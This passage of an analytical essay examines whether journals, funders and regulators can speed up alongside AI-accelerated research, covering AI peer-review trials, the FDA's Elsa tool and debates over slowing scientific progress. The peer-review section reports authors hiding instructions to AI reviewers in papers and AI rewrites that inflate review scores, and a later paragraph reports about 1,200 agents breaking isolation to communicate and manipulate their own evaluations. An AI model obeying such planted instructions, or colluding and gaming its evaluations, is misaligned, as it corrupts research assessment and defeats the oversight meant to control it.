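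Organisations and rules lasted better than emergency effort. medRxiv is still running. RECOVERY went on to test treatments for influenza and other kinds of pneumonia, and the MHRA has offered rolling reviews for ordinary medicines since 2021. Fast Grants ended, but Collison and Hsu helped found the Arc Institute in California, which gives scientists long-term money that isn't tied to a particular project. One reason was their survey of Fast Grants recipients, in which 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing grants freely.

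### What AIDS patients won

AIDS activists had already won a permanent change from the FDA. In March 1987 the agency approved AZT, the first drug for the disease. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on AZT. Few other treatments were close to approval, and people with AIDS often had only a year or two to live. That month, activists in New York founded ACT UP. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access to experimental drugs. Some ACT UP members taught themselves virology and statistics and argued with government scientists over how to design trials.

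In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, didanosine, largely because it raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In December 1992 the agency turned this approach into a rule called accelerated approval. Under this rule, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients are better off.

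In 1996, the FDA approved indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs, after a 42-day review. Drug combinations that included this class helped cut AIDS deaths in the United States by almost half the following year.

But surrogates can mislead. In the Concorde trial, British, Irish and French doctors gave AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms. The patients' CD4 counts rose, yet after three years they were no more likely to be alive than people who had waited for symptoms before taking the drug.

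Most drugs that now get accelerated approval are for cancer. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had given full approval to 29, so it often accepted another surrogate measure as confirmation. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still waiting for a decision. Some of the unconfirmed drugs may work, but patients took them for years without knowing whether they did.

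Part of that delay was avoidable. Until December 2022, the FDA had no explicit power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it granted a drug accelerated approval. Congress gave the agency that power 30 years after accelerated approval began, in the same spending law that let companies plan changes to medical software.

### The drug that the FDA held up

People who defend a slow FDA usually cite thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960, an American company, Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell it. By law, approval would come automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, objected repeatedly because the evidence of safety was poor, and she later asked about reports of nerve damage.

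In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug company Merrell withdrew its FDA application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. Later in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

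Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected to thalidomide. Her questions kept it off the US market for 14 months, during which the harm came to light in countries where it was already sold. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned anything from the delay unless someone had run better tests. The case therefore supports demanding good safety data more than it supports delay itself. During the pandemic, the RECOVERY trial produced such data quickly, but the FDA gave hydroxychloroquine emergency authorisation without it.

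### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Urgency is the condition least likely to carry over to research accelerated by AI. COVID-19 papers moved quickly because editors could make other papers wait. If half the cases in the simple queue were urgent, those would take just under three days, but the rest would take 37. If every case were urgent, all would take 20 days again. AI that speeds up hundreds of fields together would create many urgent cases without adding less urgent ones that could wait.

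Money could help a limited number of fields. Funding a hundred programmes on the scale of the $13 billion vaccine effort would cost $1.3 trillion, more than 25 times the NIH's annual spending. Governments can't take on that much risk for every promising idea, though companies may do so where they expect large profits. Good organisation is much cheaper. RECOVERY started with a public grant of about £2 million and used nurses and hospitals that the NHS already paid for.

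A single decision-maker can give personal attention to only a few problems. Chris Whitty, the government's chief medical adviser, made the final decision in Britain's first emergency funding calls, but he could not have done the same for materials science and crop genetics. A government can get some of the benefit from a permanent rule, such as requiring every hospital to accept a single ethics approval. It can also keep trial networks ready between emergencies, so that researchers with a good candidate don't have to build a network first.

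Some of the fields that AI is changing fastest have a clear measure of success. Mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, and engineers can often test a design against a numerical target. In medicine, whether such a measure exists depends on the disease. The RECOVERY trial could count deaths after 28 days, but researchers testing a drug meant to delay dementia by ten years have no outcome they can measure that soon. They could use a surrogate, such as a protein in the blood, and start the confirmatory trial before the drug goes on sale.

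## Can AI speed up the institutions themselves?

During the pandemic, editors and officials handled urgent cases faster mainly by making other cases wait. The main reply to worries about institutional lag is that AI might let them handle every case faster. If software can read a paper in minutes, it can perhaps read a grant application or a drug company's submission as quickly, and institutions would then speed up along with research. There is good evidence that AI speeds up single tasks, but much less evidence that it speeds up whole decisions.

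### Twenty-three thousand reviews in a day

The largest test so far took place at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited more than 28,000 people to assess them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in autumn 2025.

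The system went through each paper five times, looking at its story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost under a dollar each. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a human reviewer spends six hours on a report. At that rate, the same reviews would have taken about 138,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work for one person.

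Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. But the AI reviews also overemphasized minor issues more than the human ones did and contained more technical errors. The survey was voluntary, so the 5,834 responses may overrepresent people with strong opinions.

The trial was not designed to save reviewers work. Every paper still got at least two human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and organisers who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Replacing one of two human reviews with an AI review would halve the load on a conference's reviewers. In the simple queue, that would cut a load of 95% to about 48% and the average time from 20 days to two. But the trial can't show whether the decisions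 would be as good, and about half of the same respondents agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tried a more modest use of AI for its 2025 meeting, having it comment on the reviews instead of the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system of five AI models privately suggested improvements, such as explaining exactly what made a figure hard to understand. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

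Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out about 3,500 selected reviews that got no suggestions, mostly because they were already good. Counting these as unrevised lowers the rate to 22.4%, still more than twice the control group's. Two researchers who compared the old and new versions blind preferred the new one in 89 cases out of 100, though this test covered only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

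Because the reviews were selected at random, this is strong evidence that AI can prompt reviewers to improve their reviews. The suggestions had no detectable effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The suggestions added some work, since reviewers spent time on revisions and authors wrote 6% longer replies.

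### Reviewers that are easy to please

AAAI was probably wise to leave out scores. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes asking six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the two newest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds. Verma gave the models no target acceptance rate, while human reviewers know roughly how many papers a conference takes. A target would lower the models' acceptance rates but would help only if they could also tell which papers were better.

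In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR's 2026 conference. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-written. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Some of the gap may arise because most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is steadier. Agreement with a conference's decisions is also only a rough sign of judging science well.

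AI reviewers are also easy to fool, as Ananya (2026) reported in the Science News story *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model a paper along with its AI review and asked for a rewrite. The science was no better, but AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Some authors have tried the cruder trick of hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the paper. Conferences reject such papers if they notice, though a rewrite breaks no conference rule. Clearer prose deserves some credit, but if every author has papers rewritten this way, the scores will be less useful for deciding which papers to publish.

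These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard claim in the title of an October 2026 working paper that AI reviews "dominate human peer reviews at their best" (cited in Törnberg 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*). But language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output, and even the newest ones might prefer it to better work by people. A journal that used such a model as a referee might favour authors who wrote with the same model.

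### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Using several reviewers works partly because different people miss different things. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain error one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, three reviewers all miss it one time in 125. Three copies of a model with identical blind spots would miss it one time in five, the same as a single copy.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If m is the chance that one reviewer misses an error, and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the chance that both miss it is

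m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors, and the errors they miss are correlated to the same degree as their scores, which is a guess. Two AI reviewers would then both miss about 12% of errors, while an AI and a human would both miss about 6%. A journal that already has one AI review would therefore gain more from adding a person than from adding another AI.

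The problem is worse when the reviewing model also wrote the paper. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors, and the model detects 80 and corrects them before submission. If a journal then uses the same model to review the papers, the model will find none of the remaining 20, because it can't detect them. An equally skilled reviewer with unrelated blind spots would find 16. If the journal had tested the model on papers written by people, it would expect the model to catch 80% of errors and might not learn for years that it was catching almost none.

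Real models are less consistent than this, and a second reading can turn up problems that the first missed. Human reviewers share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same school of thought. But one flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of papers in many fields at once.

Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each would record its assessment before seeing the others'. Checks that don't depend on any model's judgement, such as running a paper's code or verifying a proof by machine, avoid much of the problem where available.

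### What funders allow

Many funders don't let reviewers use AI. In June 2023 the NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, largely because putting an application into an outside tool could breach confidentiality. UKRI introduced the same ban for its assessors in 2024. Journals usually have a similar rule, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026).

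Such bans are hard to enforce. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers had used AI while reviewing. When reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning promised not to use AI, the organisers put hidden watermarks in the papers to catch any who used it. Reviewers broke the promise in about 1% of all reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

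Funders use software for tasks that support assessment, such as matching applications with reviewers. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has gone further by using models trained on past decisions to flag weak proposals. People check the flagged proposals before rejecting any. The UKRI-funded cybersecurity call in which AI rejected half the applications shows why that check is needed. No large funder seems to have published evidence that AI sped up its decisions. UKRI more than halved its decision times in a pilot, but it did so by having applicants review each other.

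### Six minutes at the FDA

The FDA has been much bolder. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels, helps review trial plans and suggests which sites to inspect first. Staff disagreed about its accuracy, according to *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). In May 2026 the agency connected a new version to data from more than 40 formerly separate systems (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Reviewers can now search all of it at once instead of loading documents by hand. People still make the decisions and have to check Elsa's output, which has included invented studies.

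Officials have described large gains from AI. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* covered the agency's ambitions at the launch. The FDA has since said that tasks that took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. In 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., testified that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals, according to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*.

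None of these statements measures how long decisions take. In July 2025, a firm quoted by PharmExec (2025) complained that it was unclear how the agency defined success for Elsa. Almost a year later, Athni still described shorter reviews only as a possibility.

Cutting a task from three working days to six minutes makes it 240 times as fast but shortens an FDA drug review by less than 1.5%, because the agency aims to decide on most ordinary applications within ten months, or about 217 working days. To halve the review, Elsa would have to speed up about 36 such tasks that reviewers now do one after another. Speeding up tasks that different reviewers do at the same time would save less time.

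Staff cuts would also make Elsa's effect hard to measure. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, then rehired some. The agency missed several decision deadlines in the first half of that year, and in November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency's reported uses of AI rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, but several officials behind the programme have left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

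If Elsa makes up for missing staff, drug companies may see no improvement even though it is useful. Elsa is also riskier to use with fewer experienced people to check its output. Athni warns that one error in a shared data system can spread through a whole review, and that finding the error could take more time than the AI saved.

### Quicker reactor permits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, publishes better evidence. It compares how long its safety reviews took with how long it had planned for them to take.

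| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 122 | 99 |

Together the reviews took 19% less time than planned. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026), Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, credits AI with shortening reviews. But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on construction permits to better management, parallel reviews and the way the agency worked with its safety advisers. Three of the six projects, the two Hermes reactors and the university's, got their permits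 before 2025, before the agency's current push to use AI. The planned times are also a weak baseline, because a cautious agency may plan for more time than it needs. AI may well be helping now, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Political pressure is also pushing review times down. The NRC has told Congress that President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, Sall warned that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back".

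Applicants may be speeding up more than the regulator. Nuclear Engineering International reports that an AI tool called Gordian turned a safety analysis for one reactor design into 208 pages of a licence application in a day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the tool had some trouble distinguishing a safety limit from a normal operating range. If the applicant doesn't catch a mistake like that, the regulator must. In the drug industry, Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them. If drafting becomes 20 times as fast and review only slightly faster, applications will pile up at the regulator.

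### Why hurricane forecasters came to trust AI

The US National Hurricane Center shows that a public institution can adopt AI quickly and benefit from it. It began using AI models in June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model soon proved especially good at predicting storms' paths. Better forecasts give people more time to prepare. If a new model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as an old one's two-day forecasts, a town would have an extra day.

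Forecasters could quickly find out whether the model was accurate, because a forecast of where a storm will be on Friday can be checked by Friday night. The center updates its forecasts every six hours, so a storm that lasts eight days gives about 30 chances to compare the model with others, and a season gives hundreds. The center already scored every model it used, and it needed no new law to add another. Forecasters could also look at the new model's output without relying on it.

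Peer review has no such test. A conference may learn after five or ten years which papers mattered, but by then the model that reviewed them will be out of date. It will never learn much about the papers it rejected. A drug regulator learns about common side effects within months but may wait years for evidence of rare ones. These institutions could still test AI on old cases whose outcomes are known, if they made sure the outcomes were not in the model's training data.

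Even at the Hurricane Center, forecasters still decide the official forecast, though DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths best in the 2025 season. They have reason to be wary of relying on one model after a single good season, when people's lives depend on the result. But if the model's lead lasts, too much caution could make the official forecasts less accurate than they need to be.

### Proposals for redesign

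Some researchers think it is a mistake to fit AI into institutions built around scarce human attention, and want to change the institutions.

Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson of Texas A&M University propose splitting peer review into two tiers. AI would review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews of earlier research, and journals would label them or publish them separately. People would review experiments and other complex work. They would also review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers to check the AI's quality. Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would have less prestige, and wants hiring committees to reward the harder work.

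The plan would save a lot of reviewing, but its dividing line is questionable. Doctors use systematic reviews to decide on treatments, so a mistake in one can do more harm than a mistake in a single experiment. arXiv, by contrast, accepts review articles in computer science only after peer review. The random sample would also have to be fairly large. If people checked 50 papers out of 1,000 and the AI's rate of serious errors had doubled from 2% to 4%, they would expect to find two bad papers instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody has tried the plan yet, and Texas A&M University quotes Maddock as saying that journals would first have to agree to it.

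In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) starts from the idea that AI has made competent-looking judgement almost effortless to produce. A careful referee report used to show that somebody capable had spent hours on a paper, but it may no longer do so. Lovén argues that evidence of actual checking has become scarce, along with people's willingness to accept decisions that AI helped to make. He wants institutions to record which models and people contributed to each decision. They could also measure acceptance, for example by offering a human-only review and counting how many people choose it. Any journal could try that cheaply, but it is only a proposal so far.

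Törnberg looks further ahead, to AI agents that do research with little supervision. He would require whoever runs the agents to earn credits by reviewing before they can publish, so that reviewing grows along with submissions. UKRI's pilot of distributed peer review applied much the same principle to people. Törnberg would also have journals accept any sound result and decide separately how much attention it deserves. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that he designed and runs, already uses these rules, but he hasn't yet reported how well they work. He also proposes giving identical groups of agents different rules and comparing what they discover, an experiment that would be almost impossible with people.

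Researchers running such experiments would have to watch for collusion, because agents that review each other's papers would have an obvious reason to trade favourable reviews. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

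Political scientist Kevin Munger's suggestion requires the least new infrastructure. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, he asks academics to spend the time AI saves them on reading and on checking analyses that people outside universities now produce with AI. Universities would have to start rewarding this, because reading currently doesn't help anyone get promoted.

### What remains slow

AI can already shorten reading, checking and drafting. Where cases wait in a long queue, using AI to handle more cases with the same staff could shorten the wait by far more time than the tasks themselves take. AAAI and ICLR instead used AI to give people more advice.

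Decisions that carry legal responsibility are harder to speed up. Officials who approve a drug or a reactor have to answer for that decision, and they can do so honestly only if they understand it. AI can prepare the file, but it can't answer to a court or a legislature in their place. Lawmakers could let software decide low-risk cases, but they would first have to agree on who is liable for its mistakes.

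Consultation takes time mostly because people outside the agency, such as hospitals and patients' groups, need to work out how a rule would affect them. They would still need that time if the agency used AI to read their comments. The FDA's request for advice on generative AI drew more than 500 comments. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 170 hours to read them, or just over four weeks of full-time work. AI could reduce that to minutes, but the FDA took almost six years over its rules for software that changes, so saving a month would make little difference. AI may also encourage more people to send in long comments.

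Where people disagree about values, faster analysis may not help. Britain took 12 years to pass a law on IVF, and very little of that time went into writing it. AI could have drafted the bill faster, but members of Parliament would still have had to decide whether to allow research on embryos.

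## Has more research output meant more progress?

Speeding up journals, funders and regulators makes sense mainly if more finished research brings more progress. In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that it may not. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they consider. They call this the production-progress paradox, and they compare what AI companies and funders are doing to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

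### From more papers to less progress

They begin by arguing that a scientist can read only so many papers a year. When more appear, readers fall back on work they already know is important, and an author with an unfamiliar idea may find no audience.

Suppose a scientist has time to read 200 of the 1,000 papers published in her field each year, and 50 of the 1,000 are valuable. If she picks at random, she reads ten valuable ones on average. Then AI doubles the number of papers to 2,000 but raises the number of valuable ones only to 60. She now reads six valuable papers on average, 40% fewer than before, even though the field produces 20% more of them. A search tool that made her twice as good at choosing would raise that to 12, so the harm depends on whether AI improves reading as much as writing.

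Scientists write so many papers because their careers depend on it. Universities can easily count papers and grants, but often can't recognise real progress until years after they have to decide whom to hire. Someone who spends five years on a risky idea may have one paper to show for it, while a cautious colleague has ten. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on how particles get their mass, said that universities today would not consider him productive enough to employ. AI makes papers easier to write but doesn't change this incentive. One effect may already be visible in health research. Spick and colleagues compared the number of papers based on 36 large datasets with the number expected from the trend before 2023. According to GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), their results suggest that a surge of formulaic papers may be systematic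 and AI-assisted.

Much of this work also relies on software that scientists rarely test as carefully as a company would. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, even before generative AI, mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a tool that doctors could use. Customers tell a company when its software is faulty, but other scientists may build on a faulty result before anyone notices the error.

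Software that works can still mislead if it makes good predictions from a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will similarly make bad theories in many fields yield accurate predictions. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which an AI model trained on ten million examples predicted planets' orbits but did not learn the law of gravity.

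But accurate predictions can also expose a wrong theory. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model of Mars missed Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler noticed the error because his model was too simple to fit the observations more closely. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can often be fitted closely enough to hide such an error, so the danger is greatest where scientists use AI models in place of theories.

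Narayanan and Kapoor's last concern is that solving a problem can remove the reason to understand it. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that people began advising students to avoid the subject. Interesting questions remained, but Thurston had already proved the results that would have earned a student recognition, and outsiders found his papers hard to follow. He later thought that few living mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had at the field's peak.

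### Has progress slowed?

Nobody can count progress the way they count papers, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on indirect signs. The number of different phrases in paper titles stopped growing in the early 2000s. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though science had gained far more money and people. The economist Matt Clancy calculated that the share of prizewinning work published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

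Clancy's figure is hard to interpret because each science prize goes to at most three people a year. If scientists make more great discoveries than the committees can honour, some discoveries wait longer and the winning work gets older. A longer wait could therefore mean more breakthroughs or fewer. Collison and Nielsen's result is better evidence because a committee with more discoveries to choose from should be able to pick better ones. However, their result covers nothing after the 1980s.

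In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured progress by practical results, including the density of computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, rather than by papers or prizes. They compared the rate of improvement with the number of researchers working on it, and found that each researcher was contributing less and less. Progress in chip density had not slowed, since it kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

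### Large fields and famous papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the best evidence that too many papers can do harm. It uses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited papers received a growing share of citations as the field grew.

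| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The list of a field's 50 most-cited papers also changed less in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In small fields, a successful new paper typically took nine years to reach the most-cited 0.1%. In the largest fields, the few that reached it took less than a year, which left little chance for ideas that people needed time to appreciate.

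Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors write papers that fit with the famous ones. New ideas also interfere with each other, like sand falling on a pile. Grains that fall one at a time can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if the sand falls too fast, many small slides disrupt each other and none spreads.

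Some of the stability in the rankings arises because chance changes high citation counts by a smaller percentage than low ones. A paper that collects about 10 citations a year can get 7 or 13 by chance, which is enough to reshuffle the list. One that collects 1,000 will usually stay within about 6% of that. But chance can't explain the top papers' growing share of citations, because it would exaggerate their share more in small fields than in large ones.

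Fields also get older as they grow, and age alone might make a field settle on its classics. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans therefore estimated the effect of size while controlling for the passage of time. A tenfold rise in papers increased the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They accept that they can't rule out age as the underlying cause. If their estimate is right, a field that doubled its output, as arXiv did between 2024 and 2026, would become as settled as if it had aged four and a half years, which is a real drawback but hardly enough to halt progress.

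### The dispute over disruptive papers

The most famous evidence of a slowdown is also the most disputed. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the papers it built on. They scored each paper by looking at citations over the next five years:

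disruptiveness = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Another Nobel-winning paper, by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which extended existing theorems about electrons, scores −0.22.

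Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant, so their share shrank as the total number of papers grew.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to flawed data. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 once it is cited. The original analysis included about 970,000 papers with that score, but a fault in the plotting software left them out of the charts. They checked 100 papers that a similar database listed without references and found that 93 did have them. Papers without recorded references made up a larger share in earlier years, and when the scores of 1 were excluded, the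 decline among papers almost disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the errors were mostly in the critics' database. They looked up the same 100 papers in their own database and found 48, of which 45 had properly recorded references. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, and that the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. With the critics' own statistical adjustment, the average score still fell by 0.082.

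*Nature* published both sides on August 12, 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, Park's business school, called the remaining decline large. Both descriptions are defensible. The remaining fall of 0.082 is roughly a fifth of the original decline, but most papers score close to zero, so it is also enough to move a middling paper into the top 7%. By then the critics had softened their claim, writing in their *Nature* title only that the data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

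According to VUB, the critics submitted the correction in 2023 and waited almost three years, while volunteers fixed the plotting software within months.

The disruption index has a second problem that cleaner data would not fix. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, trace it to longer reference lists. The average paper in *Nature* cited seven others in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When a paper cites more works, the number of later papers that cite at least one of those works also rises. R then grows and pushes the score towards zero, regardless of the paper's content. After adjusting for this in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found a slight rise in disruptiveness from 2005, too small to matter for policy.

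It is also unclear whether the score measures innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) looked at the country results behind another study that used the score. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with more than 55% of their papers counted as disruptive, compared with 27% in China. Larrègue and Gingras suspect the score partly reflects how scientists in small or poorly funded systems choose their references.

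Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AlphaFold is not disruptive by this score. When a reader raised the missing references, they replied that they found Park's defence broadly convincing but would treat the result as preliminary. After the exchange in *Nature*, the result looks too weak to support a claim that science has slowed. Chu and Evans also used the score for part of their study, but their findings about famous papers don't depend on it.

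### Are ideas just harder to find?

A simpler explanation for Bloom's results is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Each new discovery then takes more people, more training and better equipment, and this extra effort produces more papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of easy discoveries can explain only part of a slowdown. Scientists have wrongly declared their fields finished in the past, as some physicists did in the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum theory. New instruments also open up new fields, with easy discoveries of their own. Park and colleagues add that disruptiveness fell at similar rates in every field, which would be odd if each were running out of easy discoveries at its own pace. But longer reference lists would lower disruptiveness scores in every field, so the similarity may be due more to how the score is calculated than to changes in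 science.

The two explanations predict different things, so researchers could test them. If too many papers are the problem, then among fields of the same age, those whose output has grown faster should progress less. Progress should also speed up if a country stops rewarding paper counts and its scientists publish less. If ideas are getting harder to find, publishing less would change little, and productivity should fall even where nobody gets promoted for writing papers.

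Computer chips fit the second description. Engineers at chip companies have little reason to publish for its own sake, and their employers soon find out whether a design works. Yet each researcher contributed much less than before, which suggests that ideas get harder to find, at least within one long-running line of work. The decline doesn't rule out a separate problem with attention in universities, where Chu and Evans's evidence comes from.

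What to expect from AI depends on which explanation is right. Science needs many more hours of capable machine work if ideas are getting harder to find. But if readers' attention is scarce, AI could make things worse unless it also helps people choose what to read.

### What happened when scientists started using AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, trained software to recognise AI-written text and ran it on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They treated an author's first abstract flagged as AI-written as the moment that person adopted AI, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors whose abstracts the software never flagged.

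Adopters went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% among those with European names in English-speaking countries. AI therefore seems to have helped many people publish work that they would have struggled to write up in English, which is a benefit even if it adds to the number of papers.

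Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if people wrote them without AI, but less likely if they used it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. This shows that readers can no longer use sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, but not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on famous names and universities. Publication is also a rough measure of quality here, because many good preprints from 2023 and 2024 had not had time to reach a journal by June 2024.

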